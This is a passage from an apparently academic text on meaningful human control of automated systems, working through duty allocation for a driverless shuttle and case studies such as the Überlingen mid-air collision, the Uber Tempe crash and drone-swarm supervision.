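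Herbert doesn't satisfy tracing, but someone else could. As with the ventilator program, engineers could test the hiring program on invented cases, such as pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's ethnicity. If the program rejected more of the Black women, the engineers would have found the bias. The test would also show whether the program tracks the relevant reasons, which concern an applicant's ability to do the job. So opacity does not by itself rule out meaningful human control. Kozlovski quotes later work in which Santoni de Sio says that being able to explain an algorithm is neither necessary nor sufficient for closing responsibility gaps.

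But opacity does make control harder to verify. Testers find only the faults they think to look for, and few people would have thought to check whether a wolf detector was responding to snow. Explanations can help, but they can also mislead. One common method uses a separate model to explain the original program's results, and it may give a plausible explanation that doesn't match what the program did. A short explanation will also be misleading if a recommendation depends slightly on each of a thousand factors.

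### When reasons do not settle the choice

Kozlovski's main criticism, which would apply even to a completely transparent system, is that reasons often fail to determine a choice. In an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, someone must choose between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career may be better, but they are not exactly equal. If they were, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would make law the better choice, and it may not. More information or computing power would not help, because there is no single best answer.

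This is a problem for tracking if a system has to act on the balance of reasons. Kozlovski imagines a program that advises an officer on dealing with soldiers who have mutinied over unpaid wages. To calculate the best response, the program would have to give exact weights to justice, deterrence and reconciliation, and there may be no correct weights. Mecacci and Santoni De Sio's scale has the same difficulty if it requires a number for every reason.

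This is also a problem for tracing. Suppose a program recommends giving an organ to one patient when the reasons equally allowed choosing another. The doctor can explain why the chosen patient was suitable, but not why he should have the organ rather than the other patient. If she doesn't know that the reasons left the choice open, she may also be less likely to question the recommendation.

Kozlovski leaves solutions to future research but mentions several possibilities. Designers could adopt a more precise standard, although their choice might be arbitrary. A person could commit to one of the options, as the philosopher Ruth Chang suggests people do when they decide what kind of life to lead. Or the program could make no recommendation in such cases, though it would not be much use if those cases were common.

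The criticism is strongest against programs that always select a single patient, which tracking does not require. A program could rule out patients for whom an organ would be unsuitable and report to the doctor that there is no decisive reason to choose one of the rest over another. It would then be responding to every reason that applies. The doctor could choose between the remaining patients herself, or the hospital could hold a lottery under a rule it had published in advance. Either way, the family of a patient who was not chosen could find out who made the choice or adopted the rule, and ask that person to defend it.

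## Allocating control in design

Tracking and tracing describe what human control has to achieve, but not which duties to give to whom. Suppose a company is designing a driverless shuttle bus to run between a railway station and a hospital. A remote operator watches six shuttles on screens and can take over any of them. Part of the route follows Mill Lane, where people cycle past parked delivery vans. Before the shuttle goes into service, someone has to decide who must do what when it meets a cyclist.

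### A procedure for designers

The designers can work through five steps:

1. **List the morally significant situations the system may meet.** On Mill Lane, a cyclist may ride out from behind a van, hold up the shuttle on a narrow stretch, or fall off and lie injured beside the road.
2. **State what ought to happen in each.** The shuttle ought not to hit the first cyclist or squeeze past the second, and someone ought to get help for the third.
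3. **Name who could make it happen.** This must be a person or an organised group, not "the system" or "all stakeholders".
4. **Check that they have the time, information, skill and authority to do it.**
5. **If they lack any of these, move the duty or change the system, and check again.**

The fourth step applies the principle that "ought" implies "can" during design, before anyone is hurt. If the person named in step three cannot carry out the duty, the designers have not yet allocated it, even if the manual assigns it to that person.

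The same person can pass in one situation and fail in another. The operator can easily get help for the injured cyclist, but avoiding the collision is much harder. To get help, she has minutes to act, can see the road through the shuttle's cameras, and can call an ambulance and keep the shuttle where it is.

### The shuttle and the cyclist

The numbers in this example are illustrative. The shuttle travels at 30 km/h, and its sensors cannot detect a cyclist behind a van until she is 25 metres ahead, a distance the shuttle covers in 3 seconds. The operator needs 8 seconds to notice an alert, understand the situation and take over. Better cameras or more training might shorten this a little, but not to 3 seconds. The operator therefore cannot have the duty to avoid the collision, and the designers have to look for someone who could act earlier.

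| Who | Time | Information | Skill | Authority | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote operator | No: needs 8 seconds, has 3 | Yes, from the cameras | Yes | Yes | Nothing that prevents this collision |
| Designer | Yes, before launch | Yes, after surveying the lane | Yes | Over the shuttle | Lower its speed |
| Road authority | Yes, before launch | Yes, if the designer shares the survey | Yes | Over the road | Build a separate cycle lane |
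| Licensing body | Yes, before launch | Only if it sees the test results | Yes, if it employs engineers | Over permits | Refuse to allow the shuttle on Mill Lane |

Lowering the speed works because the shuttle can brake without the operator. Suppose it takes 1 second to recognise a cyclist 25 metres ahead, then slows by 1.5 metres per second every second, which is gentle enough for standing passengers. Its stopping distance is the distance it travels during recognition, plus the square of its speed divided by twice the braking rate. This comes to about 31 metres at 30 km/h, so the shuttle hits the cyclist, but only about 16 metres at 20 km/h, so it stops with 9 metres to spare.

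Slowing the shuttle enough to give the operator time to take over would be far less practical. Even at 11 km/h, it would cover the 25 metres in 8 seconds and reach the cyclist just as the operator took over.

If cyclists sometimes appear only 10 metres ahead, 20 km/h is still too fast. The road authority could then build a separate lane or ban parking. If it has no room or money for this, the licensing body can keep the shuttle off Mill Lane. Some patients will then find it harder to reach the hospital, but as long as an organisation has the power and the information to refuse the shuttle access, someone can prevent the collision.

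The designer and the road authority might each wait for the other to act. The licensing body can prevent this by withholding the permit until one of them has made the lane safe. Particular people then have a duty to make sure that the shuttle never depends on an impossible action in the last 3 seconds, and nobody has a duty to perform that action.

### Four properties of a controllable system

*Meaningful human control*, by Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, gives more detail on what designers should aim for. The group, which included engineers, philosophers and designers, brainstormed four properties a system would need to satisfy tracking and tracing. They illustrate these with automated cars and a program that scores job applicants' video interviews.

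**A specified moral domain.** Car engineers already define an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which an automated vehicle can function, such as certain roads and weather. The paper adds the conditions in which it *ought* to function. For example, the shuttle might be able to pass a school at 30 km/h when it ought to go slower.

An engineer would write a model of the places, road users and situations the shuttle may meet, with the moral reasons that apply to each. She could find these reasons in accident reports, interviews and workshops, and would record where they conflict, as when a lower speed protects cyclists but makes patients late. She would also build in limits. Geofencing keeps a vehicle out of certain areas, and envelope protection, which comes from aviation, stops a pilot's commands from taking an aircraft outside its safe range. Limits on place and speed are fairly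 easy to program, but moral limits are harder because people disagree about them and often cannot measure them. The paper therefore leaves people to decide when the system may go outside its domain.

The people and the machine need **compatible representations** of the situation and of each other's abilities. For example, nobody is steering if the driver believes the car is steering while the car's software treats the driver as in control.

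For the shuttle, an engineer would specify what information the operator, the shuttle and the cyclists need about one another and how they will get it. The shuttle may need only a cyclist's position and speed, or it may also need to estimate whether the cyclist is a child or is about to turn. The engineer would then test the assumptions in the software. If one is that cyclists signal before turning, the engineer could film Mill Lane to see how many do. In hiring, the equivalent task is to make sure that the employer, the applicants and the program use the same definition of "teamwork".

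**Responsibility matched to ability and authority.** Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt a rule from earlier work by Flemisch and colleagues on human-machine systems:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

People should be responsible only for tasks they have the authority to perform, and should have authority only over tasks they are able to perform. The rule is easier to apply to tasks than to amounts of responsibility, authority and ability, which cannot be measured on one scale. Ability includes having the tools and the time, so a car that alerts its driver at the last second reduces the driver's ability. A manager who signs off a hiring program's recommendations without assessing the applicants has authority but little ability. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites the same rule to support its advice to align accountability with actual control when software agents write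 code.

An engineer would draw up a table of roles like the one for the shuttle and support each "yes" with trials. The trials should cover a tired operator at the end of a shift as well as an alert one at the start.

The rule that nobody's responsibility may exceed their authority prevents people from having too much responsibility, but it can still leave duties unassigned. For example, a design in which nobody is responsible for avoiding cyclists satisfies the rule. Designers therefore also need the list of situations, with someone named as responsible for each duty.

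Links between the machine's actions and responsible people run in two directions. The *forward link* means that people who make a morally important decision about the system know at the time that they are responsible for it. The *backward link* means that an investigator can readily trace something the system did to the human decisions behind it. According to the paper, this may demand more than tracing originally did.

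An engineer would keep a log of decisions, with names and reasons, and make the shuttle record what it detected and did. She could also draw a *values hierarchy*, a diagram that connects a general value to a specific requirement. For the shuttle, "protect cyclists" leads to "stop within sensor range", which leads to "do not exceed 20 km/h on Mill Lane". If someone later wants to raise the limit, the diagram shows that the shuttle might then fail to stop within sensor range, which would put cyclists at risk.

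According to the paper, a system that completely lacks any of the four properties is not under meaningful human control, but having all four does not guarantee such control. The properties come in degrees, and the paper gives no general rule for how much is enough. In some cases a designer does not need a rule, such as when 8 seconds are needed and only 3 are available.

### Finding the right people

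The properties say little about where to look for someone who can take on a duty. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, provides a map for this. He reviews work on weapons, driving and healthcare, derives nine principles from it, and arranges the people and organisations around a machine in three layers:

- The closest layer contains the technology, its user and any remote controller.
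- The next contains the designers and manufacturers, the people who train users, and the environment where the machine operates.
- The outermost contains government, regulators and society.

Designers identify the people and organisations in each layer and ask what each can control. Calvert also distinguishes two ways control can improve after launch. Implicit proximal updating happens as users gain experience and some machines learn. In explicit distal updating, people further away deliberately change the software, the training or the rules. The shuttle's operator might learn from experience that cyclists on Mill Lane are hard to see, but somebody at the company has to lower the speed.

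The map makes it harder to overlook the road authority or the licensing body. Its redundancy principle needs care, though. Calvert suggests that a user or remote controller can serve as a backup if other controls fail, but the shuttle's operator, who would look like a backup on a diagram, could not help in a 3-second emergency. Calvert tells designers to assess each person's knowledge and ability, which should reveal the problem, but he leaves the details to each field.

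Umbrello (2021), in *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons*, reaches a similar conclusion about distributed control from a military case. In the case, which he takes from Merel Ekelhof, a pilot bombs a military compound on a cloudy, rainy night. Planners have already identified the target, estimated the risk to civilians and chosen satellite-guided bombs. The pilot flies within range of the target, the onboard computer suggests when to release the bombs, and they guide themselves down. The pilot never sees the compound and cannot check the estimate of civilian harm.

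Someone who looked only at the pilot would find little meaningful control, even though the aircraft is not autonomous. Umbrello therefore distinguishes an *operational level*, which covers the organisation's planning and rules as well as the pilot, from a *design level*, which covers how engineers make the system respond to human reasons. He argues that people must consider both levels together, and that a "fully" autonomous weapon would still operate within limits set at each level.

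His case shows why moving a duty to planners can be right, since they had the time and information that the pilot lacked. But if a family takes shelter in the compound after the planners have finished, neither the planners nor the pilot can tell that they are there. A decision made in advance can deal with a kind of event, but not with facts that emerge later, unless the people who made it arranged for someone or something to respond to those facts. The shuttle's designer knows that cyclists ride out from behind vans, but not when one will, so the lower speed helps only if the shuttle also has sensors and automatic brakes.

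### Turning gaps into requirements

Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, apply similar ideas to software that generates text or other content. Requirements engineering is the work of establishing what software must do before people build it. Their method has four steps, which they illustrate with a law firm's program for reviewing contracts:

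1. **Describe the system.** The analyst records how often people can intervene and how well they can understand the program's reasoning. The contract program scores low on both, and mistakes in contracts are costly.
2. **Describe the human roles.** A paralegal approves or changes each suggestion, and a senior lawyer supervises the process.
3. **Pair each role with the system and look for a gap.** The paralegal is formally accountable for revisions she cannot properly check. The lawyer supervises the process but cannot see how the program reaches its suggestions, so responsibility for them may be unclear.
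4. **Derive requirements that close each gap.** The program must show its sources, its confidence and a summary of its reasoning, and must keep detailed logs. The paralegal must verify that evidence supports each change, and the lawyer must audit the logs periodically.

The method includes a table that pairs four kinds of system with five human roles and names a typical gap for each combination. In several of these gaps, a person has a duty but lacks the power to fulfil it. For example, a reviewer may have to approve results that she has no authority to modify, or an auditor may discover a violation but be unable to intervene.

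This is the most practical method for a software team because it produces sentences that programmers and managers can act on. But the new requirements also need checking. If the program suggests 200 changes and the paralegal has an hour, she has 18 seconds to verify each one. Requiring her to verify them would then recreate the gap the requirement was supposed to close. The example does not specify how much time she has, so a team using the method should include the time available in its description of each role.

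### How an allocation can fail

People can change the device (the shuttle's speed limit), its surroundings (the cycle lane) or the institutions that govern it (the permit). Any of these measures can stop working later, even if the initial allocation of control was sound.

A change to the device lasts only as long as somebody maintains it. Suppose the hospital buys the shuttles outright and a contractor, not knowing why the designer limited the speed to 20 km/h, raises it to 30 km/h to keep to the timetable. The designer still knows the reason but can no longer enforce the limit. The company might also go bankrupt, leaving nobody to correct the software. The sale contract should therefore pass on the decision log and name who takes over each duty, and the permit should lapse if nobody accepts those duties.

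Changes to the surroundings often fail in situations that the designers did not list. The cycle lane protects cyclists until roadworks close it and they have to ride in front of the shuttle again. Designers can program the shuttle to stop and alert the operator whenever it meets a situation outside its domain, but stopping is dangerous on a level crossing and harmful in front of an ambulance. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues mention methods for detecting when a machine's input no longer resembles its training data. They also accept that designers cannot foresee every interaction, and recommend creating conditions in which good behaviour is likely to emerge. This recommendation is sensible but too vague to assign to anyone as a duty. A more definite rule would require the operator to report near misses and a named engineer to decide within a week whether to add them to the list of situations.

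Institutions are especially prone to assigning duties on paper. A manual may require the operator to monitor all six shuttles at all times, a rule that protects the company more than it protects cyclists. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* objects that theories of control tend to assume a person who can always intervene with full awareness of the situation. It proposes asking whether organisations and their equipment keep people able to perceive and judge what is happening, an ability it calls "response-ability".

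This improves the check in step four. An operator who passed it when she was hired may fail it a year later without practice, so her employer has to repeat the check and provide training. The check on time is still necessary, because even a perceptive and well-trained operator cannot finish in 3 seconds a task that takes her 8.

Certification can give an institution some of the information it needs. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) argues that designers should establish from the start which functions belong to the machine and which to people. Following Missy Cummings, it also calls for strict tests to show that an autonomous system performs better than people in similar situations. Such tests would help the body that licenses the shuttle, but only for the situations they cover. A shuttle could outperform human drivers on an empty test track and still be unsafe beside parked vans.

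### Evidence that the methods work

Most of the support for these methods comes from argument and worked examples. Calvert builds his framework from existing literature and describes it as guidance to adapt, not a process to follow blindly. He says research on measuring meaningful human control is still under way.

Mao and colleagues did compare their method with an ordinary one. They asked 24 people, 17 of them computer science students, to write requirements for two medical programs, using a different method for each. Two experts who did not know which method had produced which requirements then rated them out of five:

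| Quality | Ordinary method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 3.63 | 3.67 |
| Consistency | 3.67 | 4.46 |
| Links between gaps, roles and requirements | 3.67 | 4.46 |
| Traceable reasoning process | 3.79 | 3.71 |
| Overall quality | 3.71 | 3.88 |

The new method took only about a minute and a half longer on average. It seems to have helped people organise their requirements but done little to help them notice concerns they would otherwise have missed, since the completeness score barely changed. Everyone used the ordinary method first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The study included no industrial project, and nobody built the programs to see whether the requirements prevented harm.

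Evidence about the four properties comes mainly from driving. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a 2025 study by Suryana and colleagues that applied tracking and tracing to interviews with 103 Tesla users. The study found that the cars did not always behave as drivers expected, and that some drivers did not consistently follow the rules for using the system. This kind of analysis helps locate failures but does not produce a score that would show whether a car complies.

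*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test of drivers. In a simulator, 24 people overtook traffic in a car that could steer itself, and in every automated trial the car headed for a motorcyclist without warning. In one mode, the driver and the automation both applied force to the steering wheel. In the other, the driver took over completely by turning the wheel hard enough. After each trial, participants rated whether they had enough control, whether they and the car understood each other, and whether they felt responsible. These questions correspond to three of the four properties and leave out the moral domain.

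Drivers felt less understood by the car when its steering force conflicted more with theirs. Their comments also suggested that gentle guidance in the direction they intended increased their sense of control. Designers can adjust this steering force. But a driver who feels in control may still be unable to prevent a crash, and the researchers had told participants that the automation might fail. George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary evidence for their way of evaluating control, because the participants were a small group of students and researchers from one university.

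None of these studies tracks a product from the allocation of duties during design to its performance in use. A useful trial would have several teams design the same shuttle, some using one of these methods and some not, and count how many of the duties they assign go to people who could carry them out. Comparing near misses once the shuttles were in service would provide the best evidence.

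## Allocating control in operation

The shuttle's remote operator cannot prevent a collision that develops in 3 seconds, but she must watch six shuttles while they are running, overrule one that is about to do something wrong, and take over one that has stopped and needs help. Whether she can do this depends partly on what happened before her shift began.

### Checking before the shift

Suppose a technician switches off the alert sound one afternoon to update the software, and nobody tells the operator. At nine that evening, a shuttle stops in front of an ambulance. The operator ought to move it, but she is looking at another screen and doesn't know it has stopped. If she had tested the alert at the start of her shift, she would have found the fault.

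The duty to make such a test is an example of what van den Hoven, in *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development*, calls a *meta-task responsibility*, a higher-order responsibility to make sure that one can fulfil one's other responsibilities. Sattlegger, Van Den Hoven and Bharosa (2022), in *Designing for Responsibility*, explain how it builds on two simpler duties described by the philosopher Robert Goodin:

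- A **task responsibility** for X is an obligation to see to it that X happens.
- A **negative task responsibility** is an obligation to see to it that bringing X about does no harm.
- A **meta-task responsibility** is an obligation to see to it that conditions make it possible to meet both of these.

If a clerk has to make the correct payments on Friday, for example, she and other relevant people must make sure beforehand that she can, and must not do anything that would prevent her. This is a second-order obligation like Marcus's, but it applies to a particular job with a deadline.

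The check has to come early because people at work often depend on a computer for what they know. Once her shift starts, the operator sees only what her screens show and has little time to question it. Van den Hoven therefore thinks she should rely on such a system only after inquiring whether it is acceptable. Her effort in this inquiry should be proportionate to the harm a mistake could cause.

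Designers have a matching duty to make responsible use of the system possible. Sattlegger and colleagues describe a case where designers failed to do this. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authorities used a program that scored applications for childcare benefits by their risk of fraud. Civil servants examined every application that scored above 0.8, and some that scored just below. They saw the score but not the reasons for it, so they could not tell that the program counted foreign nationality as a risk. Families had to repay tens of thousands of euros over errors as small as a missing signature. A careful civil servant could have asked how the program worked, but only the developers and their managers could have told her.

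### How much one employee can check

In *How to be a responsible slave*, Rooksby (2009) objects that van den Hoven asks too much of individual employees. Even experts cannot guarantee that complex software is free of errors, so an operator with no training in programming has little chance of finding them. She may also be unable to tell whether a false report came from the software or from a person who entered it. A junior employee could then be responsible for checking whether her managers had misled her.

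Rooksby distinguishes internal checks, which concern a person's own abilities, from external checks, which concern everything else they rely on. A man who plans to take the bus to the butcher's every Saturday to buy food for his dog must make internal checks that he can keep his Saturdays free and knows which bus to catch. If his plan depends on the shop having chicken livers, he must also make an external check that it does.

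Rooksby argues that external checks in an organisation are first the responsibility of the group, which can then assign them to people with the time and training to carry them out. Employees still have a part, since they can reflect on their working conditions when they are not under pressure and report anything odd. They need someone to report it to, such as an internal ombudsman.

This is a better allocation, but Rooksby admits that it may leave no obvious person to answer for a disaster. The shuttle company can reduce that risk by requiring a named technician to test the alerts before every shift and sign a list of any equipment that is not working. The operator then only has to read the list and refuse to start if nobody has signed it.

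### Supervising

Supervising a machine is tiring because the supervisor has to stay alert for something that rarely happens. In experiments that the psychologist Norman Mackworth published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and reported when it made an unusually long jump. Within half an hour, they were missing more of the long jumps.

Automation can also add to a supervisor's work. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* cites research from 1997 onwards showing that people may find it demanding to monitor a machine, interpret its results and notice when it fails. It also cites Sterz and colleagues, who say that effective oversight requires the power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. An employer can easily provide the power and the information but overlook self-control, which depends on shift length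 as well as the operator's character.

A duty to supervise should therefore describe something a person can keep doing. If the operator looks at each of her six screens in turn for 5 seconds, every screen goes unwatched for 25 seconds at a time. She can reasonably have a duty to look at each shuttle twice a minute and to respond to alerts, but not to notice everything as it happens.

### Overriding

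A person needs some evidence that a machine is wrong to have good reason to override it. Van den Hoven thinks that people who depend on an expert system under pressure are "epistemically enslaved", unable to think for themselves about what to do. Rooksby replies with the example of an air traffic controller who sees an aircraft heading for a runway that her computer shows as clear. She can believe her own eyes and still act on the computer's information, because it is usually more reliable than she is. If she turns out to have been right, she is excused because deferring to the computer was reasonable, not because she had no choice.

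Deferring is less reasonable when people do it without weighing the evidence, and training does not always prevent this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, diagnosed six written cases with the help of recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored about 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the others. The trial was small and used written cases, so it does not show how often doctors would make such mistakes in a hospital.

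People who cannot tell that information is false may still be able to choose a safer response to it. Rooksby discusses French police officers who shot and killed the driver of a car because a computer had wrongly listed it as stolen. They could not have known about the error, but the information did not require them to shoot. The shuttle company can apply the same idea in its rules. Stopping a shuttle for a minute usually does little harm, so the operator should be free to do so on a suspicion. She should need stronger evidence to override the software and make a stationary shuttle move.

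### Handing over

In a handover, control passes from one person or machine to another. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) combined the results of 129 studies of drivers taking over from automated cars. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average, but the averages in different experiments ranged from less than 1 second to almost 20. Drivers took longer when holding a device such as a phone or looking away from the road.

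These figures measure how soon drivers acted, which may be before they understood the situation. A driver can grab the wheel in 2 seconds and steer the wrong way. Many drivers will be slower than average, and half a second may decide whether there is a crash, so designers should allow enough time for slower drivers and have the car slow down or stop if nobody takes over.

### The collision at Überlingen

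On the night of 1 July 2002, supervision, overriding and handover all went wrong at once. A Tupolev airliner from Moscow and a Boeing cargo aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet on paths that crossed near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators, gives the times of the main events:

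| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 128 | A warning alerts a controller in Karlsruhe, who tries to telephone Zurich but cannot get through |
| 50 | The collision-avoidance systems on both aircraft warn of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev's crew to descend |
| 36 | The Tupolev begins to descend, just as its system issues an advisory to climb and the Boeing's issues one to descend |
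| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the advisory, and the pilot in command replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report that they are descending, but the controller does not notice the message |
| 8 | The Tupolev's system calls for a faster climb, and the copilot points this out |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

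All 71 people on board the two aircraft died. The Boeing's crew had followed their advisory, so both aircraft were descending.

The Zurich control centre had scheduled two controllers, but one had gone to rest about 20 minutes earlier. Management had known about this practice for years and tolerated it. The remaining controller had to cover two workstations with different radio frequencies, and for the last five minutes he gave most of his attention to a delayed Airbus. Technicians were working on the radar system, so its visual conflict warning was unavailable. The main telephone lines were off, and the backup line was faulty. An audible warning sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the control room noticed it.

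The controller had failed in part of his meta-task responsibility by not reading the required instructions for the night's technical work. But the instructions did not explain how the work would affect his equipment, and the radar system did not indicate that the visual warning was off. He also didn't know that a manager in the room was there to support him. He could have discovered some of these problems by asking questions before his colleague left. The people who planned the work could have prevented all of them by telling him what would be switched off and keeping a second controller at work.

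### Whether the Tupolev's crew faced a dilemma

The crew could not follow both the instruction to climb and the instruction to descend. Both instructions served the same duty to keep the aircraft apart, so the conflict was not a real dilemma by the tests for one. If the crew had known that the Boeing was descending, they would have had no reason to descend. Sophie, by contrast, would still have had to choose between her children even if she had known all the facts.

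The crew's conflict therefore came from ignorance, and it is fair to ask whether they should have known better. According to the BFU, they did not take into account in their decision that the Boeing had very likely received the opposite advisory. That likelihood was a strong reason to climb, because the two collision-avoidance systems coordinate with each other and the controller could not see their advisories.

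But the crew also had reasons to trust the controller. Their operations manual described air traffic control as having the highest priority in avoiding collisions. They had trained on the collision-avoidance system but had not practised with it in a simulator, because the simulators lacked the equipment. The international rules were incomplete and partly contradictory. The controller also told them that the other aircraft was to their right when it was to their left, which made the situation harder to understand.

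There was no agency gap, because the crew could have climbed. But they had about half a minute to choose between conflicting instructions. Regulators, the airline and the equipment makers had had years to prevent this conflict, and they had a second-order obligation to make sure that pilots would know which instruction to follow. The air traffic service, Skyguide, had a similar obligation to its controller. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Skyguide accepted that it had not been running its training and safety management properly.

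### What the investigators wanted to change

Three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that ICAO adopt the rule pilots now follow, under which a collision advisory overrides the controller's instruction. In 2004, the BFU added that pilots should never manoeuvre opposite to an advisory, and that ICAO should develop a way to send advisories to controllers automatically, so that controllers would not have to rely on a busy crew to report them by radio.

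The investigators also recommended that Zurich have at least two controllers on active duty at all times, telephones that automatically switch to a backup line, and a clear indication at the workstation whenever the conflict warning is unavailable. They recommended that Russian crews practise following advisories in simulators or with interactive computer training.

The ranking alone would probably have prevented this collision if the crew had followed it. The other changes matter because advisories are a last resort. A controller with a colleague and working equipment can usually separate two aircraft before they need an advisory.

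### The test car in Tempe

In March 2018, a car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel. The official investigation, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the car, travelling at 45 mph, detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact.

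The car had time to stop. It was travelling at 45 mph, or about 20 metres per second, and was roughly 113 metres from Herzberg when it detected her. If hard braking on a dry road slows a car at 7 metres per second squared, it needed about 29 metres to stop. Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019).

The original software kept changing its classification of Herzberg and never predicted her path correctly. It was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. According to Smart Cities Dive, the system detected the imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, when she was about 24 metres away. Based on the same braking figure, braking hard at that moment would have cut the impact speed to roughly 18 mph. But Uber had designed the system not to use emergency braking when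 this could only make a crash less severe, and relied on the operator to act. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

The operator was looking down at her phone. She looked up about 1 second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The shuttle's operator, by contrast, could not have prevented her collision however carefully she watched.

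The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but it also found that Uber had contributed by supervising its operators inadequately and doing too little about *automation complacency*, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Streetsblog USA reported that Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one five months before the crash, and that its Arizona test programme had no formal safety plan.

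Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020, they charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of a *moral crumple zone* helps explain why this result is troubling. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the person nearest to a machine absorbs the blame, which protects the machine's reputation and the organisation behind it.

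In Tempe, the operator was wrong to let herself be distracted, and Uber's failings do not excuse her. But Uber should have expected such lapses. An employer with many operators can predict that some will lapse without knowing which ones, just as the makers of the cancer detector can predict false alarms without knowing who will get them. Each operator would be to blame for her own lapse, and the employer for running a test in which a single lapse could kill someone.

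This does not mean that prosecutors should have charged Uber, because criminal guilt has strict conditions and it may be hard to prove that any one manager met them. But if the law can hold only the operator responsible, the company has less reason to change the conditions in which operators make mistakes. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* cites Ben Green's warning that rules requiring a human in the loop may encourage people to approve a machine's decisions automatically and shift responsibility from institutions to frontline staff.

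The Überlingen controller is a less clear example of a moral crumple zone because he did not take all the blame. He made mistakes, but he also lacked equipment, help and information that other people should have given him. To recognise a moral crumple zone, it helps to ask what the nearest person could have done with the resources they had, and who decided what those resources would be.

### Dividing fault between a driver and Tesla

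A civil court can divide fault among several parties, which a criminal conviction does not do. In 2019, a man in Florida was driving a Tesla with its Autopilot system on when he dropped his phone and reached for it. He was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle that a young woman and her boyfriend were standing beside, killing her and seriously injuring him.

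In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found the driver 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which brought its total to about $243 million. Tesla blamed the driver and said it would appeal.

The verdict doesn't put all the fault on the driver, even though he was distracted and had overridden part of the system. It also gives manufacturers a financial reason to design for distracted drivers. But the percentages, a third for Tesla and two thirds for the driver, don't measure how much control each had. They determine how much each should pay for this crash, but the driver and the manufacturer can each have a full duty to prevent the next one.

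### Supervising a swarm

One person can supervise six shuttles individually, but not every drone in a large swarm. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* describes a swarm as a group of drones that each follow fairly simple local rules but together behave in complex ways. Suppose an operator has 40 drones searching for survivors after a flood. If she looks at each camera for 5 seconds, checking them all takes more than 3 minutes, and by then the first drone will have moved. A duty to control every drone would therefore fail the test for allocating duties.

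The operator and her commander can still control the swarm's purpose, its boundaries and how it classifies what it finds. The commander decides whether the drones look for survivors or map the damage, and must be able to change this if a dam begins to fail. He also sets boundaries, such as where the drones may fly and when they must return. Boundaries should cover the data too, because the images could later be used for a military purpose that nobody agreed to when the rescue began.

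Classifications need the most care because the operator may not notice mistakes in them. If the software marks warm shapes as possible survivors, it may miss someone whose body has cooled in the water or who is sheltering under a roof, and that person will not appear on the operator's screen. Someone with medical knowledge should help set the classification before the search and test it on difficult cases. During the search, the screen should show areas where the drones' view was unclear, so that the operator can send a team or another drone.

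Some researchers favor adaptive autonomy, in which the swarm would take over tasks when measurements such as its operator's heart rate, eye movements or brain activity suggest that she is overloaded. This could prevent errors, but the swarm could also take control when she is least likely to notice. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* recommends that operators be able to see when and why the swarm's autonomy changes, and to reverse the change. The screen could also show the operator's current role, so that she knows which decisions are still hers.

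Monitoring operators in this way creates further problems. Software trained on typical people may misread an operator whose attention works differently and take tasks away from her unnecessarily. An employer might also use data about her fatigue to decide whether to promote or discipline her. And if the swarm takes over whenever a search becomes difficult, she will get little practice at the decisions she is there to make, so the rescue service has to give her regular exercises in handling difficult cases herself.

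When something goes wrong, the service also has to find out what kind of failure it was. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* distinguishes people who were overloaded or lacked competence, people who knowingly broke a reasonable rule, and people who reasonably disagreed with the rule. An operator who missed a survivor because she had 30 alerts in one minute belongs in the first group. Disciplining her would not help the next operator, who would face the same overload unless somebody changed the system.

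## Allocating control in oversight

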